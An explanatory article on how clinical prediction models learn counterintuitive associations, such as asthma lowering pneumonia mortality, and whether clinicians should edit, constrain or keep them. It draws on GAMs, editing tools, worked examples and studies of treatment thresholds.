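# Should expert priors override counterintuitive associations that a model has learned?

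## The asthma rule and what a learned association means

A predictive model estimates the chance of an outcome, such as death, hospital readmission or loan default, from the records of earlier cases. In machine learning, a training procedure fits the relationships between inputs and outcome to the data, so nobody specifies them in advance. These relationships are called learned associations. Occasionally one contradicts the expert prior, which is what specialists in the field believed before they saw the model. Some researchers would then correct the model by hand, some would keep the association and find out what produced it, and some would have the model estimate a different quantity. The best-known example comes from a 1990s pneumonia project, in which a model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die.

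### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). People with mild cases are also usually more comfortable at home. Under the group's plan, a doctor would enter a patient's findings on arrival and get back an estimate of the risk of death. High-risk patients would be admitted, and low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics.

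The data came from 78 American hospitals and covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia who were discharged between July 1987 and December 1988. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on these records. Clinical experts picked 46 patient features, among them age, asthma, blood pressure, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. Of the patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died.

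The database included only hospital patients, so the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They acknowledged this assumption and explained that they could not avoid it, because a trial that assigned patients to home or hospital at random would send some severely ill people home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had already given the same warning in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The clinicians on the project wanted a mortality of about 1% among the patients whom a model labelled low risk, and one of Ambrosino's rule sets met that standard. It labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of them died, but all 1,521 had received hospital care.

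Rule learning, the method in that paper, produces statements of the form "if these findings, then this outcome". For example, one rule that Ambrosino and colleagues print labels patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 as low risk, which would not surprise a doctor. The project became famous for a different rule, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The rule learner produced it on one of the pneumonia datasets, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had trained neural networks for the project. The rule does not appear in the 1995 or 1997 papers.

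The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that relied on the model's predictions to decide whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

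The neural networks were harder to fix than a list of rules because nobody could read them, yet they were the most accurate models. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, since they were trained on the same records. They knew how to repair that fault, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnancy. If pregnant women with pneumonia also get prompt and aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective, and no one would know until some of them had been sent home. The group chose logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each input a single weight. Its weight for asthma also had the wrong sign, but a person could see and change it.

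### How much accuracy the project gave up

Caruana and colleagues report a wide gap on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Random ranking would score 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1.

That gap overstates the sacrifice. The figures come from a second, much smaller dataset of 2,287 patients, where the outcome was any "dire" event: death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. In the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues report 0.863 for the best network and 0.774 for logistic regression on 686 test patients. But logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half the training data, and they suspect that its variable selection went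 wrong on the full set. A rule learner, whose rules a doctor can read, scored 0.851 on the same patients.

On the 14,199 inpatients, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02. The 1997 comparison measured how many of the patients predicted to survive died, and all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Choosing a readable model over a more accurate one therefore meant giving up fairly little accuracy here. The choice would be harder where the gap is really as wide as 0.86 against 0.77.

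### Reading the association in a GAM

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, or GAM. This is a model that adds up one separate curve per input:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so its expected value $E[y]$ is just the probability of death, $p$. Each $x_j$ is one input (age, say), $f_j$ is the curve for that input, and $\beta_0$ is a constant that sets the baseline. The function $g$ converts the probability into log odds:

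$$g(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Without the conversion, two risk factors that each add 60 percentage points would give a patient a 120% chance of death. Log odds can take any value, so the model can sum the contributions and convert the total back into a probability. A probability of 50% is a log odds of 0, and a probability of 10% is about -2.2. Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 10% risk to 23%.

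The curves in a GAM can bend, and logistic regression is the special case in which they are all straight lines. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age is at about -0.25 for patients under 50 and rises to about +0.35 for those 85 and over. A person can look at each curve separately and change one without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues also fitted a version with extra terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which they call a GA2M.

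The readable GAM and GA2M had the highest AUCs on the 4,352 test patients, at 0.854 and 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural network was not in this comparison, but an AUC 0.02 above logistic regression's would put it about level with the GA2M.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted GAMs to the same database, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. With the other recorded features held fixed, the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with asthma (about -0.22 in log odds), 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease, and more than 30% lower for those with chest pain. Nobody on the 1990s project had noticed the last two associations, which supports the worry about what else the networks contained.

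### How good the clinicians' explanation is

The 2015 paper presents the intensive-care explanation as fact. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, is more tentative. The doctors thought it over and said that the pattern was "probably" true, and that hospitals probably admitted most asthmatics immediately, possibly even to intensive care. The models could not confirm this because none of the 46 features records whether a patient went to intensive care. Caruana also gives a second explanation, that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner.

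These two mechanisms have different consequences when a model decides admissions. A patient the model sends home loses the intensive treatment but keeps the benefit of arriving early, because someone who comes in on the second day of an illness rather than the fifth probably has a milder pneumonia wherever the treatment takes place. If early arrival explained most of the association, the asthma rule would be less dangerous than the usual account implies.

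The way asthma was recorded may also contribute to the pattern. The database uses the same code for "no asthma" and for "the record does not mention asthma". A patient who arrives confused and close to death cannot give much of a medical history, so some of the sickest asthmatics may have been counted as non-asthmatic. This is a guess, but it would make asthma look protective even if intensive care had no effect. The association with chest pain may have a similar explanation. Caruana and colleagues suspect that a history of chest pain, like asthma, leads to earlier and more aggressive care. But the 1997 list calls what seems to be the same variable pleuritic chest pain, meaning a sharp pain on breathing. That is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself, and a patient has to be alert enough to report it.

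Studies of other illnesses also link asthma to lower mortality. The meta-analysis *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* pooled data on COVID-19 patients in Spain and found that the odds of death with asthma were 0.78 times the odds without it, and 0.73 times among hospitalized patients. In the cohort study *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, every patient had severe sepsis and was already in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. This result is harder to reconcile with the clinicians' explanation, because admission to intensive care cannot by itself explain a difference between patients who were all admitted. But the stable-asthma group had only 125 patients, sepsis is a different illness from pneumonia, and doctors may move asthmatics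 to intensive care earlier in their illness.

So the explanation is a plausible conjecture, and probably part of the truth. A fair chance that asthmatics survived because of their treatment was enough reason to withhold the networks, since using them could have led to asthmatics losing that treatment.

### Association, cause and care

An association describes groups in the data, such as the lower death rate among patients with asthma than among otherwise similar patients. A causal effect compares the same patients under two conditions, for instance how many would die with asthma and how many without it. A GAM gives only associations, however readable it is. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the shape of the curves for the other features, which should not happen to a causal effect. The warning still applies to newer work. Garcia-Carretero,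 Valle Borrego and colleagues analysed 431,092 Spanish admissions in *Cardiovascular Comorbidities as Key Drivers of In-Hospital Mortality in Pneumonia*. They begin by noting that nobody has examined whether the weight models give to heart disease reflects a true causal effect.

For an admission decision, though, even the causal effect of asthma is not quite the right quantity. The doctor cannot take the asthma away. What the doctor controls is the care, so the useful number is how this patient would fare without it. Two kinds of risk need separate names here:

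- Risk under current care is the chance of death given the treatment such patients usually received when the data were collected.
- Untreated risk is the chance of death if the treatment in question were withheld. The patient may still get other treatment.

Lengerich and colleagues call these effective risk and underlying risk. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana described underlying risk as "the risk before treatment" and said that the troublesome patterns are statistically true in the data but wrong for the intended use.

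Asthma leads doctors to give intensive care, and intensive care prevents deaths, so care is a step on the path from asthma to the outcome. People often call the resulting gap between the two risks confounding, but this is not strictly accurate, because a confounder would be a common cause of asthma and death, and intensive care does not cause asthma. If the clinicians were right, arriving at those hospitals with known asthma may really have lowered a patient's chance of dying, because of the care it prompted.

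The word "confounding" fits when the question is what intensive care does, because asthma affects both who gets the care and who dies. A simple comparison of treated with untreated patients is then misleading. Varoquaux's *Indication bias* describes the general problem that doctors may give a treatment only to sicker people, so the treated and untreated groups in a model's training data are not comparable. "Confounding by care" is a loose name for the whole distortion, in which patients who would be at higher risk without treatment look safer because they got more of it.

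### An invented example

A difference in treatment is enough to produce the reversal. Suppose 10,000 people have pneumonia, 1,000 with asthma and 9,000 without. Under ordinary care, 20% of the asthmatics and 12% of the others would die. Intensive care cuts each risk by three quarters, to 5% and 3%. Because doctors know asthma is dangerous, they give intensive care to 90% of the asthmatics but only 10% of the others.

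| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Risk under ordinary care (untreated risk) | 20% | 12% |
| Risk under intensive care | 5% | 3% |
| Patients in intensive care | 900 | 900 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 900 × 0.05 = 45 | 900 × 0.03 = 27 |
| Patients in ordinary care | 100 | 8,100 |
| Deaths in ordinary care | 100 × 0.20 = 20 | 8,100 × 0.12 = 972 |
| All deaths | 65 | 999 |
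| Observed mortality (risk under current care) | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Log odds of observed mortality | -2.666 | -2.081 |
| Log odds of untreated risk | -1.386 | -1.992 |

The asthmatics are worse off under either kind of care, and yet fewer of them die. Statisticians know this sort of reversal as Simpson's paradox. In log odds, the observed difference between asthmatics and others is -2.666 minus -2.081, or about -0.59. The untreated difference is -1.386 minus -1.992, or about +0.61. (The real association in the pneumonia data, at about -0.22, was a good deal weaker than the invented one.)

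A GAM trained on these 10,000 records, with asthma as its only input, would put the asthmatics 0.59 below the others, which correctly describes the records. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of -0.59 more precise. A high AUC on new patients from the same hospitals would not expose a problem either, because doctors there would treat the new patients in the same way.

The figure also depends on hospital policy as much as on asthma. If doctors had given the example's 1,800 intensive care places to 18% of each group, with the disease itself unchanged, observed mortality would have been 17.3% with asthma and 10.4% without, and the model would have associated asthma with higher risk.

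Caruana pointed out in 2017 that the same model can suit one user and endanger another. An insurer budgeting for next year's patients should use the 6.5% risk of death for asthmatics, provided that hospitals keep treating them as before. A doctor deciding whether an asthmatic patient needs intensive care should compare the 20% risk without it to the 5% risk with it. If the hospital concluded from the 6.5% figure that asthmatics didn't need intensive care and withheld it from all 1,000, 200 of them would die, compared with 65 before. This leaves open which of these numbers the model should give and who should decide.

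## The case for correcting the model

Caruana and colleagues would have doctors decide whether to correct the model and make any changes before anyone uses it on patients. The model is meant to help decide whom to admit, and a low risk score for asthmatics is misleading for that purpose, however well it fits the records. Ideally, the model would be trained on cleaner data. If hospitals assigned intensive care at random, asthma would no longer influence who received it, and a model could learn the risk without intensive care from the patients who didn't get it. But some of those patients would probably die as a result, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomize care for this purpose. Developers therefore have to train on records of ordinary practice, which include the effects of treatment, and somebody has to check what the model learned.

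Caruana and colleagues think that any condition, not just asthma, can look protective if it worries doctors enough that they treat it early and aggressively. If further investigation showed that this had happened with chronic lung disease and chest pain, they would delete or redraw those terms too. They also assume that boosted trees and other opaque models contain oddities like those in their own curves, but hidden from view. In a readable model, a doctor can recognize the asthma error at a glance, and correcting it means changing one number. Their readable models were also the most accurate ones they tried on the pneumonia data, so they lost no accuracy by using them.

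### Five repairs and what they assume

A person can delete the asthma term from a finished GAM or redraw it. Caruana and colleagues also list three repairs that work with any kind of model but require training it again: without the asthma feature, without the asthmatic patients, or with those patients' outcomes changed to deaths. In the invented example of 10,000 patients from the previous section, the repairs would give these predicted risks of death:

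| Repair | Asthma | No asthma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| Delete the asthma term | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Redraw it, with asthma 0.61 above no asthma | 18.6% | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| Drop the asthma feature and retrain | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Retrain without the asthmatic patients | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Relabel the asthmatic patients as deaths and retrain | 100% | 11.1% | 20.0% |
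| Untreated risk, for comparison | 20% | 12% | 12.8% |

Deleting the term treats asthma as having no effect on untreated risk. That is false in the example, but the model at least stops rating asthmatics as safer than other patients.

Deletion barely moves the average prediction, because the training software centres every curve. It subtracts the curve's mean over the $n$ training patients and moves that amount into the constant $\beta_0$, so that

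$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_j(x_{ij}) = 0$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$ for patient $i$. In the example the constant is about -2.14, and the asthma term contributes -0.5265 for each of the 1,000 asthmatics and +0.0585 for each of the 9,000 others. Those contributions sum to zero, so deleting them leaves the average log odds where it was. (The average probability slips from 10.6% to 10.5% because the conversion from log odds is not a straight line.) An uncentred model could hold the same pattern as a baseline of -2.081 for people without asthma and a weight of -0.585 for asthma. Setting that weight to zero would give everyone the non-asthmatics' 11.1%, and someone would then have to readjust the baseline.

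To redraw the term accurately, the editor has to know roughly how dangerous untreated asthma is. The 0.61 in the table is the true difference, which we know only because the example is invented.

Dropping the feature and retraining works only if no other input carries the same pattern. The pneumonia records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the retrained model could partly reproduce the asthma effect through them. Retraining without the asthmatic patients is sound only if they would fare like other people with the same findings, and it discards what their records show about age or blood pressure.

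The rationale for relabelling is that patients who receive aggressive treatment would have been in danger without it. Caruana and colleagues concede that this confuses receiving care with dying. In the example, relabelling raises the predicted risk for asthmatics to 100%. The pneumonia database has no field for intensive care, so nobody could limit the relabelling to the patients who received it.

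### GAM Changer

In 2015, redrawing a curve meant writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free browser tool that lets a doctor do it with a mouse. Each curve appears as a row of short flat steps. The user selects part of the curve and can drag its steps up or down, join its two ends with a straight line, flatten it to its average or to the value at its left or right end, or set it to zero.

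The user can also make a stretch rise (or fall) throughout. For this the tool uses isotonic regression, which looks for the smallest change that gets rid of every dip:

$$\min_{t_1 \le t_2 \le \dots \le t_K} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k (s_k - t_k)^2$$

Here $s_k$ is the old score of step $k$, $t_k$ is the new one, and $n_k$ is the number of patients on that step. Suppose a step with a score of 0.5 and 300 patients comes just before a step with a score of 0.3 and 100 patients. The procedure moves both scores to 0.45, which is closer to the score of the step with more patients.

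Wang and colleagues built several safeguards against careless edits into their tool. One panel recalculates accuracy and AUC after every change, for all patients, for those in the selected range, or for a subgroup such as women. Another shows how the patients affected by an edit differ from the rest. The tool records each edit with the time and a note explaining the reason, lets the user undo it, and will not save the model until the user has confirmed every change.

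Two physicians on the team tried the tool on real models. One had trained a GAM on 26,564 children to predict who would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician flattened the dip, suspecting that doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked and so began sepsis treatment too late for it to count in the model. For breathing rates above normal, the group chose the monotone tool because a straight line would have erased a plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who do not need sepsis treatment. Most very low blood pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but the group still raised the score for them because the physician preferred a false alarm to a missed case.

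The other model was the pneumonia GAM. Its risk curve fell sharply after age 100, so the group set the risk there equal to that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000, disproportionately women. It changed the prediction for two survivors from survival to death, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The group also smoothed a jump of almost five percentage points between ages 86 and 87 and set the effect of asthma to zero.

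Wang and colleagues watched seven data scientists use the tool for about an hour each on a model of loan repayment. Their average ratings on a seven-point scale were 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. They had volunteered through the message board of a GAM software library, so they were probably inclined to like the tool. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own work, and several already removed them by dropping features or retraining. Two had to do so because American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, and some learned patterns make no sense as a reason.

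The seven participants disagreed about what to edit. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than applicants with a little. Five participants thought this plausible, since people without debt may have no experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one left it alone, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first. The study shows that people like the tool and can use it, but it did not test whether edited models lead to better decisions. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there.

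### Does an edit invent a number?

A participant who works in finance worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Redrawing a curve may replace an association learned from thousands of records with one doctor's opinion.

Wang and colleagues reply that edits should be small and cautious. They did not make up a positive value for asthma, although they accept that one could argue for it. They took the score for people over 100 from slightly younger patients, and their monotone tool changes the curve as little as possible. The edits stay on record, and anyone who disagrees can reverse them. Leaving the curve alone doesn't avoid the problem either, since the hospital would then be using a score of -0.22 for asthma, which doesn't measure the risk it needs to know.

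This reply works well when the decision depends on a threshold. If the hospital in the invented example used the unedited model and sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it would send home only the asthmatics. Deleting the term would be enough to get them admitted, whether their untreated risk was 15% or 20%. The reply works less well when the exact figure matters, such as when two patients need the last intensive care bed.

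The accuracy panel cannot show whether an edit is right, because it compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which already include the effect of treatment. Raising the asthmatics' predicted risk in the example from 6.5% to 18.6% brings it close to their untreated risk of 20% but makes it fit the records worse. Whether it is more cautious to raise or lower a prediction also depends on the disease. Wang and colleagues note that in prostate cancer screening a false alarm is much riskier than a missed case, so there they might lower a doubtful curve. They accept that their safeguards would not stop a biased or malicious editor, and call for guidelines on when and how to edit.

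### Checking a whole model

The asthma error is easy to spot, but most curves are harder to judge. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues had two senior physicians and the model's developer review a complete GAM. The model predicted which patients at a German university hospital would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The team reviewed 85 curves in four hours, found problems in 33 and removed 18.

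Some of the removals were clearly right. Five concerned a blood-clotting test that the hospital began measuring differently in 2019, so the learned pattern would not hold for new patients. But the most common complaint was that nobody could tell what a curve meant, which applied to 17 curves, while only 13 contradicted medical knowledge. Most curves looked at least slightly wrong, and the team removed only those with a clear problem that affected many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues call this rule vague and expect that another team would have chosen differently. They also noticed that team members tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence.

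The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680 after the review. Nearly all of the gain came from removing five terms for pairs of inputs, since the model had scored 0.681 before the developers added them. Removing the other 13 curves made almost no difference to the AUC. This supports the claim that edits do little harm to predictive performance, but it is not evidence that the edits were correct.

Language models can now do some of this checking. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that language models can describe a GAM's curves and help to debug them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, tested a language model without showing it any curves. They trained eight models, including neural networks and boosted trees, on data from a stroke trial and made 24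 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

This weakens the 1990s argument that nobody can check a neural network for other patterns like the asthma one. A hospital could also correct the asthma pattern without a readable model, by entering each asthmatic patient's findings into the network as if the patient did not have asthma.

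There are reasons for caution, however. Liu and Yang's prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw, a reversed effect of 0.29 in log odds, but it missed it in all three runs, and the real asthma association is smaller than that. It also listed an average of 17 problems for each clean model. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because they described steps that were real but small. Someone with medical knowledge would still have to go through the list.

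### Clinicians in the training loop

Clinicians can also intervene while the model is being built. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents HACHI, a framework in which an AI agent reads patients' notes and proposes yes/no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. The agent answers the questions for every patient, fits a simple weighted model using a few of the questions, and keeps replacing questions with more predictive ones. Doctors and data scientists then review the result, change the instructions or the data, and start another round. Each review takes one to two hours.

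One team wanted to predict brain injury in children seen at two emergency departments after a blow to the head. The first model had an AUC of 0.92, but clinicians distrusted two of its five questions. One was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score for consciousness, and so reflected how staff write notes. The other was about bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually discover from the scan that the model should help them decide whether to order. After the team removed children whose diagnosis or scan result was already in the notes, the same model had an AUC of 0.88.

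The second model had an AUC of 0.90, but a normal coma score in children aged two or over raised the predicted risk. The team added a rule instead of changing that weight by hand. The agent could select a question only if the sign of its weight matched the sign the language model predicted on clinical grounds. The third model also had an AUC of 0.90, so the rule did not measurably reduce performance. In the last round, the team gave the two hospitals equal weight, which raised the AUC at the smaller site from 0.71 to 0.86 and the overall AUC to 0.91.

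The sign rule would probably have kept a question about asthma out of the pneumonia model, which amounts to dropping the feature and retraining. In HACHI, the expert prior comes from a language model. Clinicians can rewrite the agent's general instructions but cannot directly edit how it defines a question. *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), by HACHI's developers, acknowledges this limitation.

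Clinicians helped more by supplying information than by overruling the model's weights. In a second project, on kidney injury after surgery, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70 after clinicians had the agent consider the type of operation as well as the patient and asked it for more specific questions. Feng and colleagues tested both models only on past records and say that hospitals would need to validate them on new patients before using them.

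### Rules of fairness

One of the data scientists who raised the score for applicants without debt did not think the pattern was false. The reason for the edit was that a lender should not punish people for having no debt. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general argument. "Deontological" means based on duties and rules, as opposed to consequences. They hold that some inputs should never count against a person, whatever pattern the data contain, and that developers should build this into training with a monotone constraint:

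$$f(x, z + \delta) \ge f(x, z) \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0$$

Here $z$ is the protected input, $x$ is all the other inputs, and $f$ is the score. If $x$ stays the same, increasing $z$ can never lower the score.

In Wang and Gupta's main example, models trained on records of American law students predict who will pass the bar exam from college grades and law school admission test scores. An ordinary neural network sometimes gave students lower predictions for better grades. Among students with a test score of 15, it rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. The cause may have been overfitting, since few students had such combinations of grades and scores. But Wang and Gupta point out that clean data could produce the same pattern, for instance if one large university gave every student a 2.7. If law schools used the predictions for admissions, an applicant could lose a place by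 having earned better grades, which Wang and Gupta consider unfair whatever the cause. A GAM with constraints on both inputs predicted the result correctly for 94.97% of test students, compared with 94.89% without the constraints.

Evidence that experts are often wrong about risk does not weaken this argument, because the rule is not a prediction. Wang and Gupta mention American transplant policy, which gives sicker patients a higher score for ethical reasons. A hospital could similarly decide that asthma must never lower a patient's priority for a bed, even if asthmatics really do survive more often. But the model would then produce a priority score, and a doctor who read it as a probability of death could be misled. Wang and Gupta apply their argument only to scores that determine a benefit, such as a scholarship or a credit rating. The constraint also covers only people who are alike on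 every other input, so the group it is meant to protect can still receive lower scores on average because of Simpson's paradox.

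## The case for keeping the association and learning from it

Most of the repairs in the previous section make the model a worse description of the patients in its training data. Redrawing the asthma curve, for example, removes accurate information about hospital care in the late 1980s. Some users need an accurate description of those patients. A curve that looks absurd to a specialist may also be the only sign in the records that a treatment works, or that doctors start one too late.

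### Uses that need risk under current care

Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, define risk under current care as

$$P(T \le t_{\mathrm{hor}} \mid X(0))$$

where $T$ is the time until the event, $t_{\mathrm{hor}}$ is the end of the period of interest (30 days, say) and $X(0)$ is what the doctor knows about the patient at the start. The formula has no term for treatment. The developer counts every death within the period, whether or not the patient got treatment along the way. The estimate carries over to new patients only if doctors treat them as they treated the old ones. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Nobody in its development data took statins at the outset, but some people started later, and the developers ignored this. The result suits a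 population in which some people will go on to take statins. It is too low for someone who never will.

Several uses of a prediction model don't change treatment policy. Doctors can tell Covid-19 patients what to expect under standard care, as Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*. Researchers can also pick participants for a trial of a new treatment, which needs people who do badly despite existing care. If the asthma curve were redrawn to show higher risk, a pneumonia trial might recruit many asthmatics who were already doing well. The original curve also suits bed planning, because if good treatment gets asthmatics home early, their beds become free early.

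Comparisons between hospitals need this quantity too. England's official measure, NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)*, divides the number of patients who die by the number who would have died at average English rates, given the characteristics of the hospital's patients. A hospital can compare itself with its own past in the same way. In the invented example from the first section, 65 of 1,000 asthmatics died. If the hospital then became careless about sending asthmatics to intensive care, 130 of the next 1,000 might die. The unedited model predicts 65 deaths, so the ratio would be 2.0 and somebody would probably investigate. The redrawn model, which protects asthmatics at admission, puts their risk at 18.6% and predicts 186 deaths. The ratio would then be 0.7, which would make the hospital look excellent and hide the loss of treatment.

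But people don't keep to these uses. Prosepe and colleagues reviewed 33 papers on early Covid-19 models. In 21 of them, the developers recommended their model for decisions about starting treatment, although they hadn't accounted for treatment in a way that suits such decisions. So if the asthma curve were left in place, telling doctors not to use it for admissions would be a fairly weak safeguard.

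### How a treatment threshold bends a risk curve

Lengerich and colleagues treat confounding by care as a source of information. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. One example is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Two common severity scores for intensive care, APACHE II and SOFA, have a creatinine cutoff at 3.5 mg/dL. The danger from failing kidneys presumably grows smoothly through that level, so if the death rate changes abruptly there, a change in care is a likely reason.

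At any level $x$ of such a measurement, the observed risk is a mixture:

$$r(x) = (1 - \pi(x))\,u(x) + \pi(x)\,t(x)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the untreated risk, $t(x)$ is the risk with treatment, and $\pi(x)$ is the share of patients treated. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight versions of this by combining four ways a treatment might help (flattening the risk, capping it, lowering the measured substance itself, or giving everyone the same benefit) with doctors who follow a threshold either strictly or loosely. The invented numbers below illustrate a treatment that flattens the risk at 12%, with a threshold at level 4.

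| Level of the measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Risk with treatment | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Observed risk, strict threshold | 5% | 10% | 15% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Share treated, loose threshold | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Observed risk, loose threshold | 5% | 10% | 14.7% | 16% | 13.3% | 12% |

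If doctors strictly follow the treatment threshold of 4, observed risk climbs to almost 20% just below it and then jumps down to 12%. If they follow it loosely, the risk curve has a rounded peak instead. Either way, the sickest patients die less often than moderately sick ones. The ideal threshold would be 2.4, where the untreated risk reaches 12%, so untreated patients between 2.4 and 4 run an avoidable risk. A jump or peak in the curve could therefore point to patients whom doctors should treat sooner.

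### Two tests for a suspicious curve

Lengerich and colleagues wrote one test for jumps and another for reversals, and applied both to the curves of a GAM. They built the GAM from many small decision trees, because trees can learn a sudden step that smoother methods blur. Each curve is then a series of steps with boundaries $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and heights $y_1, y_2, \dots$

To test for a jump at boundary $t_j$, they replace the curve between the two neighbouring boundaries with a straight ramp and leave the rest alone:

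$$\tilde f(x) = y_{j-1} + \frac{x - t_{j-1}}{t_{j+1} - t_{j-1}}\,(y_{j+1} - y_{j-1}) \quad \text{for } t_{j-1} \le x < t_{j+1}$$

They then compare the two versions:

$$T_d = \ell(f) - \ell(\tilde f)$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the outcomes that actually occurred. If $T_d$ is positive, the step fits the records better than the ramp does. To find reversals, they calculate the slope around each boundary, note only whether it is positive or negative, and use a standard method called changepoint detection to locate the places where the sign switches. They also refit the model on 100 random resamples of the patients, which gives a confidence interval for each result.

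The reversal test looks only for peaks. A valley usually has a biological explanation, since the body works best within a certain range and risk rises on both sides of it, as with body temperature and blood sodium. A peak would mean that moderate illness is more dangerous than severe illness. This is hard to explain by biology alone, but a treatment that severe illness triggers and moderate illness does not could readily explain it. In the pneumonia data, the creatinine curve has both shapes, with a valley at 1 mg/dL, which is healthy, and a peak at 3.5 mg/dL.

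Neither test would have caught the asthma pattern, because an input with only two values cannot have a peak. The same is true of chest pain and chronic lung disease, the other two conditions that were associated with lower odds of death in the pneumonia data. (Lengerich and colleagues found these reductions with every type of model they used.) To notice these patterns, someone had to expect the opposite sign. So the expert prior is useful for finding patterns worth investigating, even if nobody uses it to change the model.

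### What the intensive-care records contained

Besides the pneumonia data, the study used three successive releases of MIMIC, a research database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Lengerich and colleagues included only patients admitted to intensive care, for a total of 24,509 hospitalizations in MIMIC-II, 27,349 in MIMIC-III and 76,540 in MIMIC-IV. The releases span three decades at one hospital, so the team could see whether a curve changed as medical practice changed. For MIMIC-IV, they also plotted how often doctors gave particular treatments at each level of a measurement.

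In MIMIC-IV, the risk of death was highest for patients with creatinine between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that, by more than in MIMIC-III. Use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters blood around the clock, rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis and closer monitoring had made severe kidney failure less deadly than moderate failure, and suggest that more patients with lower creatinine might benefit from the same care.

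On the sodium curve, risk is low between 135 and 145 mEq/L and rises on either side. In all three releases, however, risk falls again starting at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Doctors also gave more water and electrolyte solutions to patients above 150. Lengerich and colleagues think doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little.

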